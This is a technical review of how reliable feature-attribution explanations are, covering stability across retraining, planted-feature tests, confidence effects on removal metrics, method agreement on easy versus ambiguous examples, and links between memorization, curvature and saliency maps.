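A stability test changes something that should not affect the explanation, then explains the same input again. The smallest such change is to run the explanation method a second time. Common versions of SHAP fill in the features they leave out with values from a random sample of other data, so their output varies between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan application that a model confidently refused. For the same model and applicant, one run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

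A larger change is to retrain the model with a new random seed. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, fine-tuned one speech model nine times for each of several tasks, such as identifying the speaker or the action that a spoken command asks for. For each pair of runs, they took the 20% of the input with the highest attribution scores and measured the overlap:

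inter-seed agreement = (number of parts in both top 20% sets) / (number of parts in one top 20% set), averaged over all inputs

The retrained models were right at least 99% of the time and agreed almost completely in their predictions, but their attributions agreed much less. The overlap was below .6 for most combinations of method and input type, and integrated gradients, the most consistent method, did not exceed .5 on most tasks. For comparison, two random selections of a fifth of the input would overlap by about .2. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, was barely above a random baseline in most cases.

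Overlap was much higher when the researchers altered whole words and the task was to understand a command. Shen and colleagues suggest that such decisions depend on a few specific words, so the models have few ways to differ. Evidence about who is speaking is spread over the whole recording, so each model may use a different part of it.

Low stability is hard to interpret because retrained models may rely on different evidence, in which case faithful explanations of them should differ. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested whether differences in explanations reflected differences between models. They used sets of almost equally accurate models that predicted house prices or wine quality. When SHAP ranked different features first for two models, they changed each feature slightly to see whether each model was more sensitive to its own top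 feature than the other model was. The pairs failed this test in 76% of such cases for houses and 66% for wine, which suggests that many of the differences came from SHAP and not from the models. However, the models were mostly collections of decision trees, and the top feature differed within pairs in only 10% to 12% of cases.

Hwang and colleagues changed the training seed and the explanation seed separately to compare their effects. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on small datasets, while rerunning SHAP caused more on large ones. They also found that replacing the random sample with a few cluster averages made SHAP more stable, but could move its scores far from those computed with the full data. A method can therefore be stable without being faithful, for example if it always highlights the first word of a review.

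The measured reliability of an explanation also depends on when training stops. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency for words that people had marked as evidence. The accuracy of their RoBERTa models settled after one epoch, but the two measures kept fluctuating. The marked words stayed the same, so the fluctuations came from changes in the models.

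### Planted features

Researchers can also test an attribution method on a case with a known answer. For example, they might add a rare word to many training reviews of one class until the network relies on it, then check whether the method ranks that word first. As Jukić and colleagues point out, the main limitation is that this gives the true importance of only a few inserted words.

He and colleagues designed a version that follows the network through training. They train an existing network to respond to a planted pattern and save copies along the way. For each copy, they record the probability of the class that the pattern should trigger and the share of the pattern that the attribution method highlights. If the method is faithful, the two should rise together. In one image example, the correlation between them was .98 for a plain gradient map and .61 for LIME.

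Planting a pattern avoids deleting anything from the input, but it assumes that the network has learned at least part of the pattern. It also changes the network, so the test evaluates the explanation method and cannot show that a particular explanation of the original network was right. A strong, isolated pattern is probably easier to find than the mixed evidence in an ordinary review.

### How confidence distorts the comparison

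Removing words cannot lower a probability by more than its starting value. A confident prediction at .99 can lose up to .99, and a borderline one at .55 can lose at most .55. The practical limit is often much tighter, because a network with two classes may still give each about .5 when it sees an empty text. Carton and colleagues call the drop from the whole text to the empty one the null difference, and use it to rescale both measures. With the definitions above, this amounts to

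normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

normalized sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / null difference

Higher is better for both. Values below 0 are set to 0, and values above 1 are set to 1. The table shows the calculation for two invented reviews whose explanations are equally good relative to what is possible.

| | Confident review | Borderline review |
|---|---|---|
| p(whole text) | .99 | .55 |
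| p(without the top words) | .60 | .51 |
| p(top words alone) | .89 | .54 |
| p(empty text) | .50 | .50 |
| Comprehensiveness | .39 | .04 |
| Sufficiency | .10 | .01 |
| Normalized comprehensiveness | .80 | .80 |
| Normalized sufficiency | .80 | .80 |

The confident review's explanation looks almost ten times better on raw comprehensiveness, but the borderline review's explanation looks better on raw sufficiency because its predicted probability could fall only a little.

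Carton and colleagues found this in a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. The classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so an explanation that highlighted nothing in the comment "makes sense. have a good one" counted as almost perfectly sufficient.

The training record uses the same kind of probability as a removal test. Cartography averages readings of this probability into its confidence score. If the network's final prediction matches the label, the last reading is also the starting probability for a removal test. Sorting examples by training record therefore partly sorts them by how much a removal test can change their probability.

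The finished network can still assign a high probability to its prediction for an ambiguous or hard example, as the four reviews from the invented training run show. The final probability of the predicted class is .99 for the wonderful review and .60 for the slow-then-moving one. For the paint-dry review, the network assigns only .15 to the recorded label and .85 to the wrong one. The dreadful review ends at .98, although the data map places it among the ambiguous examples.

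Agreement tests have no such ceiling, because a correlation does not depend on the overall size of the scores. Jukić and colleagues found lower agreement for easy examples than for ambiguous ones. For the same set of explanations, a removal test could therefore give better results on the easy examples and an agreement test better results on the ambiguous ones, even if both are calculated correctly.

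How much a model's confidence matters has to be measured each time. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compared the reasoning that language models write before answering in eight languages, and found it more faithful in languages with less training text. On knowledge questions, the probability of the final answer accounted for 87% of this trend, while no measure of the model's confidence in its written reasoning accounted for more than 5%. On reasoning tasks, the probability of the final answer accounted for none of it, and the best measure of confidence in the written reasoning accounted for 19%. The percentages are imprecise because they come from only eight languages, and *The Reliance Hypothesis* treats only the contrast between the two kinds of confidence as robust.

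### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of easy and ambiguous examples would match them on the finished network's probability for the class it predicted. Cartography's confidence is unsuitable for this because it averages over earlier epochs and refers to the recorded label rather than the predicted class. Edin and colleagues' results suggest matching on text length too, because they think long texts contain many words whose removal has no effect, which dilutes the average.

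Normalization helps where matching is impossible, but it makes borderline cases noisy. In the table above, a change of .01 in one output would move the borderline review's normalized score by .20 and the confident review's by .02. Another option is to measure drops in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which have no upper limit. However, a fall from .99 to .97 then counts about 14 times as much as a fall from .55 to .53.

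Every score also needs a random baseline from the same inputs, such as the effect of deleting the same number of random words. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each removal score by its random baseline, so a value above 1 means better than chance. A single baseline for the whole dataset is not enough, because random deletion may affect one group of examples more than another.

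The comparison should use several tests, as Jukić and colleagues advise, because each has different weaknesses. If easy examples scored better only on raw comprehensiveness, the model's confidence alone could explain the difference. That explanation would be less likely if they scored better on normalized comprehensiveness, normalized sufficiency and stability under retraining.

Matching on confidence can also hide a real effect. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked language models to rate their confidence as high, medium or low, and measured how much their explanations helped others predict their behaviour. In the leading proprietary models, explanations given with high confidence helped more, although the ratings did not predict whether the answers were correct. Smaller open models showed no consistent pattern. If confident predictions are easier to explain, matching removes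 that advantage along with the distortion, so researchers should report results both with and without it.

Matching also changes which examples are compared. Among predictions above .95, the remaining ambiguous examples are likely to resemble the dreadful review, which the network fitted late. Undecided examples, like the slow-then-moving review, drop out. Any remaining difference between the groups might then be an effect of memorization, and checking this would require a separate memorization score.

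## Easily learned and ambiguous examples: when attribution methods agree

Intuition suggests that attribution methods should agree most about easy examples, but Jukić and colleagues found less agreement about them than about ambiguous ones.

### The experiment

The study used four collections of English text, each with two classes. IMDB contains film reviews and SST contains sentences from film reviews, both labelled positive or negative. SUBJ contains snippets about films, labelled subjective or objective. TREC contains questions, labelled by whether the answer is a person or some other entity. The smallest collection is TREC, with 2,632 questions, and the largest is IMDB, with 25,879 reviews.

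Jukić and colleagues trained two networks on each collection. One was a Bi-LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions and has about 1.7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other was DistilBERT, which has about 67 million parameters and had already been trained on a large body of general text. They trained each network for five epochs and repeated every run with five random seeds.

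They explained the networks' decisions with four methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, and a SHAP variant of each. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's scores over several baselines, and GradSHAP averages gradients at random points between the input and randomly chosen baselines. The agreement for one example is the average Pearson correlation over the six pairs of methods.

The researchers grouped examples by how many of the five epochs the network classified them correctly in. Examples with five correct epochs were easy, those with two or three were ambiguous, and those with none were hard. They left out examples with one or four. Under this rule, the wonderful review is easy and the paint-dry review is hard. The slow-then-moving review, with three correct epochs, and the dreadful review, with two, are ambiguous.

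| Dataset | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard | Easy, with tying | Ambiguous, with tying | Hard, with tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | .28 | .48 | .40 | .52 | .74 | .57 |
| SST | .24 | .36 | .30 | .57 | .63 | .55 |
| TREC | .33 | .50 | .32 | .49 | .62 | .40 |
| IMDB | .34 | .42 | .36 | .48 | .59 | .51 |

In the ordinary network (the first three columns of figures), agreement was higher for ambiguous examples than for easy ones in every dataset, by .08 to .20. Agreement for hard examples was about the same as for easy ones on TREC and IMDB, and somewhat higher on SUBJ and SST. Agreement therefore stands out for the ambiguous examples, on which the network wavered, rather than rising steadily with difficulty.

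But agreement was low everywhere. Even the highest correlation in the ordinary network, .50, means that one method's scores account for only a quarter of the variation in another's.

Jukić and colleagues do not name the network behind these figures, but it is almost certainly DistilBERT, because its average agreement over all examples (.31, .28, .35 and .36 on the four datasets) lies between the easy and ambiguous figures each time. The Bi-LSTM's averages were .66, .65, .52 and .72, higher than the figure for any group. They describe the same pattern for their unregularized models in general, but give group averages for only one.

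The paper also does not specify whether the grouped examples came from the training data, though it reports overall agreement on the test set. If the groups came from the test set, the network never trained on these examples, so "easy" means that it classified them correctly early in training by generalizing, and the ambiguous group would contain no memorized examples. If they came from the training set, the ambiguous group could include both undecided reviews and mislabelled ones that the network fitted late, and the result could partly reflect memorization.

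The paper's significance tests for this table compare each group with and without tying. They do not compare easy examples with ambiguous ones, so they don't show how reliable the difference between those groups is. The best evidence that the difference is real is that it has the same sign in all four datasets, both with and without tying.

### What tying changes

A text network turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and then into a second list, called a hidden state, that also reflects the surrounding words. If the hidden states of all the words in a review become nearly alike, it is hard to trace the network's decision back to particular words. Tying is a regularizer, a penalty added during training to encourage a desired property. It keeps the hidden states distinct by penalizing the average squared distance between each word's hidden state and its embedding.

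The penalty changed DistilBERT's F1 score, a measure of how well it classifies, by at most .02 on any test set. Agreement rose in every group, by between .08 and .33. A second regularizer, conicity, which spreads out the directions of a text's hidden states, worked less reliably. It raised DistilBERT's average agreement from .31 to .48 on SUBJ but left it almost unchanged on SST and TREC.

A developer who wants explanations that agree could therefore train with tying from the start. An auditor who receives a finished network cannot, because retraining it with the penalty would produce a different network. Explanations of the new network might agree better without applying to the old network's decisions.

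### Smooth, crowded neighbourhoods

To investigate the cause of the difference, Jukić and colleagues examined the model's representation of the whole text, the list of numbers it computes just before the final decision. They measured how much this representation changes when the input embeddings change slightly (the gradient norm), and how far it lies from the representation of the nearest other example.

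In the ordinary network, cartography's confidence score had a correlation of −.39 with the gradient norm and −.53 with the distance to the nearest neighbour. Variability had correlations of .46 and .64 with the same two measures. Easy examples thus tend to lie close to many others, in regions where small changes have little effect, while ambiguous examples tend to lie in sparse regions where the effect is large.

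Their hypothesis is that an easy text contains a lot of evidence for the same answer. Weakening one piece of it hardly changes the output, so methods that trace such changes have little to measure. They suggest that in an ambiguous text the network detects evidence for both classes, and a small change could reverse the decision, which makes it clearer which words matter.

Their own results with tying count against the part about smoothness. With tying, the average correlation between gradient norm and confidence fell to about zero, and the one between gradient norm and variability fell from .46 to .06. If smoothness caused the difference in agreement, that difference should have shrunk too, but averaged over the four datasets it only went from .14 to .13. The clearest case is SUBJ, where variability and gradient norm were uncorrelated with tying, yet agreement was still .22 higher for ambiguous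 examples than for easy ones. On SST the correlation became negative, so the more variable examples tended to be in the smoother regions, and agreement was still higher for ambiguous examples.

Smoothness may still contribute, because a correlation over all examples can fail to show a difference between the groups at the extremes. But smoothness is unlikely to be the main cause in the tied networks.

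The idea that easy texts contain more evidence has some independent support. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) measures how much an input helps a given type of model predict the label, compared with having no input. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, easy-to-learn examples had the most information that DistilBERT could use, followed by ambiguous ones and then hard ones. But this measures total usable information, not the number of separate cues. All the usable information in a review could come from the single word "wonderful", and such a review should be simple to explain.

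### How redundant evidence separates the methods

A small model shows what happens when there are several cues and each is sufficient. Suppose a classifier describes a review by three numbers between 0 and 1: the strength of its praise for the film (x₁), the strength of its praise for the acting (x₂), and whether the word "film" occurs (x₃). Its score is

score = 6 × min(1, x₁ + x₂) − 3 + 0.2 × x₃

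and it answers "positive" if the score is above 0. The two kinds of praise add up until they reach 1, after which more praise makes no difference.

The wonderful review praises both film and acting at full strength, so its values are (1, 1, 1) and its score is 3.2. The usual conversion turns this score into a .96 probability of "positive". A lukewarm review, "A fairly watchable film", might have the values (.4, 0, 1). Its score is then −0.4 and its probability is .40, which makes it a borderline case. The table lists each method's scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃, with zeros as the baseline.

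| Method | Wonderful review | Lukewarm review |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0, 0, 0.2 | 2.4, 0, 0.2 |
| Deletion | 0, 0, 0.2 | 2.4, 0, 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 3, 0.2 | 2.4, 0, 0.2 |
| SHAP | 3, 3, 0.2 | 2.4, 0, 0.2 |

For the lukewarm review, all four methods give the same scores. For the wonderful review, the correlation between gradient times input and integrated gradients is −1. The praise is above the ceiling, so a slight change in either kind of praise has no effect and its gradient is zero. Integrated gradients follows a path from an empty review to the full one. Praise affects the output only in the first half of that path, so each kind receives half of 6.

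Jukić and colleagues did not test gradient times input or deletion, though. The four methods they used all compare the input with a baseline, which protects them from this failure. DeepLIFT also gives the wonderful review scores of 3, 3 and 0.2, because it compares only the two ends of the path and divides the total change proportionally between the two kinds of praise.

A slightly more complicated model separates DeepLIFT from integrated gradients too. Suppose that praise for the acting counts only above half strength, and then counts double:

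score = 6 × min(1, x₁ + 2 × max(0, x₂ − 0.5)) − 3 + 0.2 × x₃

For the wonderful review, DeepLIFT still gives 3, 3 and 0.2, but integrated gradients gives 4, 2 and 0.2. Along the path from the empty review, praise for the film counts from the start, while praise for the acting counts only from the halfway point. The total reaches the ceiling two-thirds of the way through, before praise for the acting has contributed as much as praise for the film. The correlation between the two methods drops to .85. For any review below the ceiling, including the lukewarm one, each feature adds a separate amount, so the two methods agree exactly.

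Redundant evidence alone can produce the pattern seen in the experiment, where agreement is lower on a confident prediction than on a borderline one. It has not been shown to be the cause in DistilBERT, where agreement on easy examples was far below .85, so there must be other sources of disagreement. A test would be to count how many words in each easy example are sufficient by themselves and check whether agreement falls as that number rises.

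In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) test attribution methods on networks whose weights they set by hand, so that they know what the networks compute. A network trained on data with known relevant features might not use those features, or might use others as well. The same reasoning applies to these toy models.

Even when the computation is fully known, people can disagree about which scores are right. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, require a faithful score to have the same sign as the feature's effect on the output. For smooth classifiers of continuous data, every method that meets this requirement gives scores with the same signs as the gradient. By that standard, the zeros for the wonderful review are correct and the threes from integrated gradients are not. Sundararajan and colleagues, however, designed integrated gradients because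 they considered such zeros a failure. Potyka and colleagues' standard suits pixels better than words, because a pixel's brightness can change slightly, whereas a word is either present or absent.

The disagreement matters in practice, whichever side is right. A reader who sees only the gradient display of the wonderful review will find one coloured word, "film", and may conclude that the classifier ignores praise.

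### From agreement to trust

Explanations of ambiguous examples do not necessarily deserve more trust. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that using agreement as a test assumes that most methods are close to the truth, and that they cannot verify this assumption.

Some of the four methods also use similar calculations, so their agreement is not independent evidence. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP matched perfectly on the Bi-LSTM. They differed on DistilBERT, but the methods still fell into two families there. Correlations within a family (DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, or integrated gradients with GradSHAP) ranged from .30 to .71, while correlations across families ranged from .17 to .30. The group averages combine both kinds of pair. If the higher agreement on ambiguous examples came mainly from pairs within a family, it would show little more than that similar calculations give similar results on those examples.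 The paper does not break down the groups by pair, which would settle this.

Methods can also agree because they fail on the same examples. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, built mosaics of four photographs, two from a target class and two from other classes, and measured how much of each method's positive importance fell on the two target photographs. If some images were hard to explain, all methods should do badly on the same mosaics.

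The methods' results showed no clear pattern of correlation across mosaics when the classes were easy to tell apart, such as tabby cats and sports cars, or when the mosaics drew on all thousand ImageNet classes. A mosaic that was difficult for one method could be easy for another. When the classes were two similar breeds of mountain dog, all the methods did badly and some correlations came close to 1, especially among SHAP, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ (the last two mark image regions using a late layer of the network). Fresz and colleagues conclude that the methods tend to work individually, "but some of them fail jointly."

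They correlated quality scores across images, whereas Jukić and colleagues correlated word scores within a text. The hard cases in the image study were also pairs of similar classes, not examples with an unsteady training record. The parallel is still a reason for caution, because in both studies the methods were most alike where the network had trouble deciding. The low scores for the dogs may not reflect a flaw in the methods, because if the network cannot tell the breeds apart, an accurate explanation would spread the importance over all four photographs.

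The experiment is also limited by the size of its models. DistilBERT was a small, compressed model even at the time, and larger models may produce more disagreement. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared explanation methods on criminal-justice and credit data and suggested that disagreement may increase with model complexity. The lower agreement on DistilBERT than on the Bi-LSTM fits that suggestion, although the two networks differ in design as well as size. Jukić and colleagues also say that their findings may not carry over to models trained for other tasks.

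It is unknown whether the difference between easy and ambiguous examples would persist in a larger model. There appears to be no published replication on a newer model.

### Explanation quality by correctness

Newer studies group explanations by whether the model was right or how confident it was. This is only a rough substitute for training history, since a trained model can also be confident about an example it learned late, like the dreadful review.

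Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before answering a question about a picture. They blurred parts of the picture in order of importance, in some tests also blanking words of the question, and tracked the probability of the model's original response. If the ranking is accurate, this probability should fall quickly in the deletion test and recover quickly in the insertion test, which restores the same parts in the same order. They rescaled each curve between its highest and lowest points, which removes much of the distortion from the model's starting confidence. The table gives the results for their method, VTRACE, averaged over three sets of questions.

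| Test | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, picture only (lower is better) | .333 | .398 |
| Insertion, picture only (higher is better) | .644 | .636 |
| Deletion, picture and question (lower is better) | .171 | .176 |
| Insertion, picture and question (higher is better) | .626 | .640 |

Only the first row shows a sizeable difference. All eight attribution methods in the study, not just VTRACE, did worse on wrong answers in that test, on all three sets of questions. When the test also removed words from the question, deletion scores were better for wrong answers than for correct ones in 21 of the 24 combinations of method and question set. So an auditor who tested only the picture would conclude that explanations of wrong answers are less faithful, but testing the question as well would usually lead to the opposite conclusion.

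These tests also concern the whole written response. An explanation of the final answer alone might behave differently.

### Explanation quality by confidence

Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *VITAB-A*, studied a different kind of explanation, the citations that a model itself produces. They showed four models a table, a question and the correct answer, and asked which cells supported the answer. On average, the models cited the right cells about 34% of the time when the table was an image, 26% when it was formatted text, and less than 1% when it was in JSON, a nested data format.

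The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether a citation was right. Alqurnawi and colleagues scored the match as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy, so a perfect score is 1. The averages for the three formats lay between .50 and .62. A model that always reported 50% confidence would have scored at least .75, because its confidence could never differ from accuracy by more than .5. A citation is part of the model's output and not a post-hoc explanation, so this result does not apply directly to highlighted words, but it does show that a model's confidence in an answer can fail to match the quality of the evidence it offers.

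The largest test of whether an explanation can warn of a wrong answer comes from medicine. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether attribution maps reveal a model's mistakes after it moves to another hospital. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on X-rays from one American hospital. They then evaluated more than 300,000 decisions per model across that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each decision was whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models reported were false alarms.

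For each decision, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of attribution inside the chest region by the share of the image that the region covers. They then calculated how often a correct report scored higher on this measure than a false alarm, where .5 is chance. At the training hospital, the figure was .48 for the convolutional network and .52 for the transformer. The model's margin, the distance between its score and the threshold for reporting a finding, distinguished correct reports from false alarms better, at .65 and .66.

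In Hanoi the convolutional network's maps became informative about whether its decisions were correct, scoring .62, though its margin still did better at .69. Among decisions with similar confidence, those with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Hanoi. An error detector fitted at the training hospital therefore got worse in Hanoi when it used the maps. Across all sites and both models, adding the maps to confidence improved error detection by no more than .011.

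This measure captures how plausible a map looks. A map that highlights the chest looks sensible, but the network may have relied on the wrong thing inside the chest, or on a marker at the edge of the image that the map doesn't show. Sarpong and Commey make the same objection to tests that compare attributions with regions marked by people, because a method can match the marked region perfectly even when the model used something outside it. The X-ray results therefore show that a reader who trusts a prediction because its map looks right gains almost nothing beyond what the model's confidence already provides, but they don't show that the maps were unfaithful.

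When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, much of the improvement in Hanoi disappeared, and the typical figure for the convolutional network was .53 instead of .62. Most of the difference between the hospitals came from which findings the model reported and how often each was wrong. The easy and ambiguous texts that Jukić and colleagues compared may differ in a similar way, for example in length or in how confident the finished network was. Their experiment did not match the groups on either, so part of the difference in agreement could come from the kinds of text in each group rather than from how the network learned them.

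## Memorized examples: what attribution to input features can and cannot show

The finished network gives the review "Dreadful. Even Harcourt the butler looked bored." a probability of .98 for "positive", and the highlighting marks "Harcourt" and "butler". Suppose the highlighting is as good as it can be, so that deleting the two words lowers the probability to .05 and other attribution methods mark the same words. A reader still can't tell from it why the network treats a butler's name as praise. The reason is one mislabelled record in the training data, which the highlighting can't show because it only marks words in the input.

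*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which a network classifies a photograph of a cat as a chair only because its training data contained that photograph with the label "chair". A map that highlights the cat's ears could accurately show which pixels produced that answer.

Feature attribution describes how a trained network's output would change if the input changed. The memorization score instead measures how the output for the same input would change if the network had been trained on different data. The faithfulness criteria that Shanklin and colleagues compare all concern changes to the input of a fixed network, so an explanation can do well on every one of them without showing how the prediction depends on the training data.

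Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. What the network learned from the record is now in its weights, so an explanation of the computation doesn't need to include where the weights came from. But an auditor who wants to know whether to rely on the answer, or how to correct it, needs to find the wrong label.

*Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) offers a way to connect a highlighted feature to the training data. It inserts a feature that occurs in only one training example into other examples with the same label, and compares the effect with that of a random feature:

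score = average of [log P(label, with the unique feature) − log P(label, with a random feature)]

An auditor could insert "Harcourt" into other positive reviews, then do the same with a rare name that is absent from the training data. If the typical probability of "positive" is .90 with "Harcourt" and .80 with the other name, the score is about .12, which suggests that the network learned something specific to "Harcourt". The test requires the training data and a suspect word, which the highlighting can supply.

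### Why some explanations are unsteady

An attribution map can also change a lot when the input hardly changes. A calculus argument gives a reason to expect this of memorized examples, but it has a gap.

For a function f of the input x, the gradient ∇f lists the slopes, one per feature. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives, which give the rate at which each slope changes as each feature changes. For a small change d in the input,

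∇f(x + d) ≈ ∇f(x) + H d

‖∇f(x + d) − ∇f(x)‖ ≈ ‖H d‖ ≤ ‖H‖ × ‖d‖

Here ‖d‖ is the length of d, and ‖H‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of H. The gradient can therefore change by at most about ‖H‖ times the size of the input change. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact version of this bound. If ‖H‖ stays below some ceiling along a path from one input to another, the gradient changes by at most that ceiling times the length of the path.

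Suppose a classifier's score is 50 × x₁ × x₂. At the input (.02, .01) the gradient is (.5, 1.0), so the second feature ranks first. At (.01, .02) the gradient is (1.0, .5), which reverses the ranking. The two points are only .014 apart, and the score is .01 at both. ‖H‖ is 70.7, so the bound allows the gradient to change by at most 1.0 between them, and it changes by .71.

If the score is 5x₁ + 3x₂ instead, the gradient is (5, 3) everywhere, because every second derivative is zero. This gradient is about five times as long as in the other model. The agreement study by Jukić and colleagues found higher gradient norms for ambiguous examples, along with more agreement between methods. This doesn't conflict with the argument from curvature, because the gradient norm is based on first derivatives and measures how strongly the output responds to a change, while curvature is based on second derivatives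 and measures how quickly that response changes. Either can be high without the other. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) also treats them as separate terms in its bounds on how easily a small change can overturn a prediction.

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), mislabelled examples contributed about ten times as much as clean ones to the norm of the gradient with respect to the network's weights. This gradient is easy to confuse with input gradients, but it measures how strongly an example affects the weights during training, not which parts of the input matter.

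Dombrowski and colleagues tested how steady explanations are for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Adding slight random noise to the 10,000 test images reduced accuracy only a little, but the explanations of the noisy images correlated much less with those of the original images. Penalizing ‖H‖ during training made the explanations steadier, and so did weight decay, a common penalty that keeps the weights small.

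An explanation can be unsteady and still be faithful. Both gradients in the 50 × x₁ × x₂ example are correct at their own points. However, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) found that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs usually made it steadier and lowered its infidelity score, so some of the fluctuation is noise.

### How curvature tracks memorization

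Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, propose input loss curvature as a measure of memorization that takes little compute and needs only one training run. The curvature for a training example is ‖H‖² averaged over all epochs, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the network's loss on that example with respect to the input. Computing all of H would be slow, so they estimate ‖H‖² by shifting every pixel slightly up or down at random, squaring the length of the resulting change in the gradient, and averaging over several shifts.

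They compared the result with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores using cosine similarity, where 1 means two lists of scores are proportional. The similarity was .82 on CIFAR-100 and .72 on ImageNet for networks trained with weight decay, and .73 and .66 without it. These figures make the agreement look stronger than it is, because cosine similarity, unlike correlation, does not subtract the averages first. If half the images had a memorization score of 0 and half had 1, a measure that gave every image the same value would reach .71.

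The label-flipping experiments are better evidence. Garg and colleagues mislabelled between 1% and 10% of the images, trained the network until it fitted the wrong labels, and ranked all images by curvature. On a scale where 50% is chance, curvature distinguished the mislabelled images with a score of at least 99.9% on handwritten digits, 93% to 97% on CIFAR-10 and 84% to 91% on CIFAR-100.

Without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of identical pictures with different labels, such as "girl" and "baby". Feldman and Zhang's scores missed these pairs. No map of the pixels could show why the network gives such a picture one label rather than the other, because both copies have the same pixels.

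Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, prove that curvature limits memorization. If the loss lies between 0 and L, then with high probability

memorization ≤ (expected curvature) / L + c

The proof assumes, among other things, that the training procedure is stable and generalizes well, and that the example has a close neighbour in the data. The formula uses the curvature of networks trained without the example, whereas an explanation concerns a network trained with it. The result is also only an upper limit on memorization, so an example can have high curvature without being memorized.

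The theorem rules nothing out if the constant c is greater than 1, because memorization scores never exceed 1. This constant contains error terms multiplied by the number of training examples. One is roughly 4m × γ / L, where m is the number of examples and γ reflects how far training loss can differ from loss on new data. With 50,000 examples, γ / L would have to be below 0.000005 to keep this term under 1. Ravikumar and colleagues rely on experiments to show that the relationship is close to linear in practice.

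A result from October 2026 counts against using curvature to judge single examples. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on small sets of photographs. They generated 10,000 images and counted how many were near-copies of training images. The average curvature of the training images rose along with copying. When copying began, the copied images had higher curvature than the others. Once copying was heavy, the model reproduced every training image, some far more often than others, and an image's curvature did not predict how often. Copy counts differ from a classifier's memorization score, so this result does not refute Garg and colleagues.

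### The gap in the argument

The argument so far suggests that memorized examples have high curvature and should therefore have unsteady gradient maps. However, the memorization studies measure the curvature of the loss, while the maps usually explain the class score. With two classes, let s be the score for the recorded label (its log-odds) and p the corresponding probability. The two Hessians are then related by

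H of the loss = p(1 − p) × (∇s ∇sᵀ) − (1 − p) × (H of the score)

where ∇s ∇sᵀ is the table of products of the score's slopes. If the score is a straight-line function of the input, its own Hessian is zero and its gradient map never changes. The loss still has curvature, because of the first term.

The invented reviews illustrate this. If the score is linear with a gradient of length 2 in every epoch, the loss curvature averaged over the five epochs is .04 for the wonderful review, .17 for the dreadful one and .67 for the slow-then-moving one. These differences come entirely from how long each review's probability stayed near one half, even though all three maps are perfectly steady. Some of the measured link between curvature and memorization may arise the same way.

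Both terms also shrink as p approaches 1. The dreadful review ends training at p = .98, so much of its average curvature comes from earlier epochs. The curvature studies do not settle whether the finished network's map is less steady for such an example than for an easy one.

### Networks trained on random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution methods respond to large-scale memorization. They shuffled all the labels in MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), then trained networks to fit more than 95% of the shuffled data. Because the labels were unrelated to the pictures, the networks could fit them only by memorizing. They then used each method to make saliency maps of the same test images for these networks and for networks trained on the true labels. If a method reflects what a network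 learned, the two sets of maps should differ.

| Method | Map from the random-label network |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Substantially different |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) | Substantially different |
| Grad-CAM | Different, with more scattered regions |
| Gradient times input | Signs change, but the digit is still visible |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, but the digit is still visible |
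| Guided backpropagation (discards negative values while computing the gradient) | Some change, but most of the digit still has positive importance |

Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake the integrated-gradients map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation. The map still shows the digit's outline because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. Background pixels in these images are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the network has learned. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts this as a failure and notes that it conflicts with the theoretical argument for these methods, which relies on their scores adding up to the change in output.

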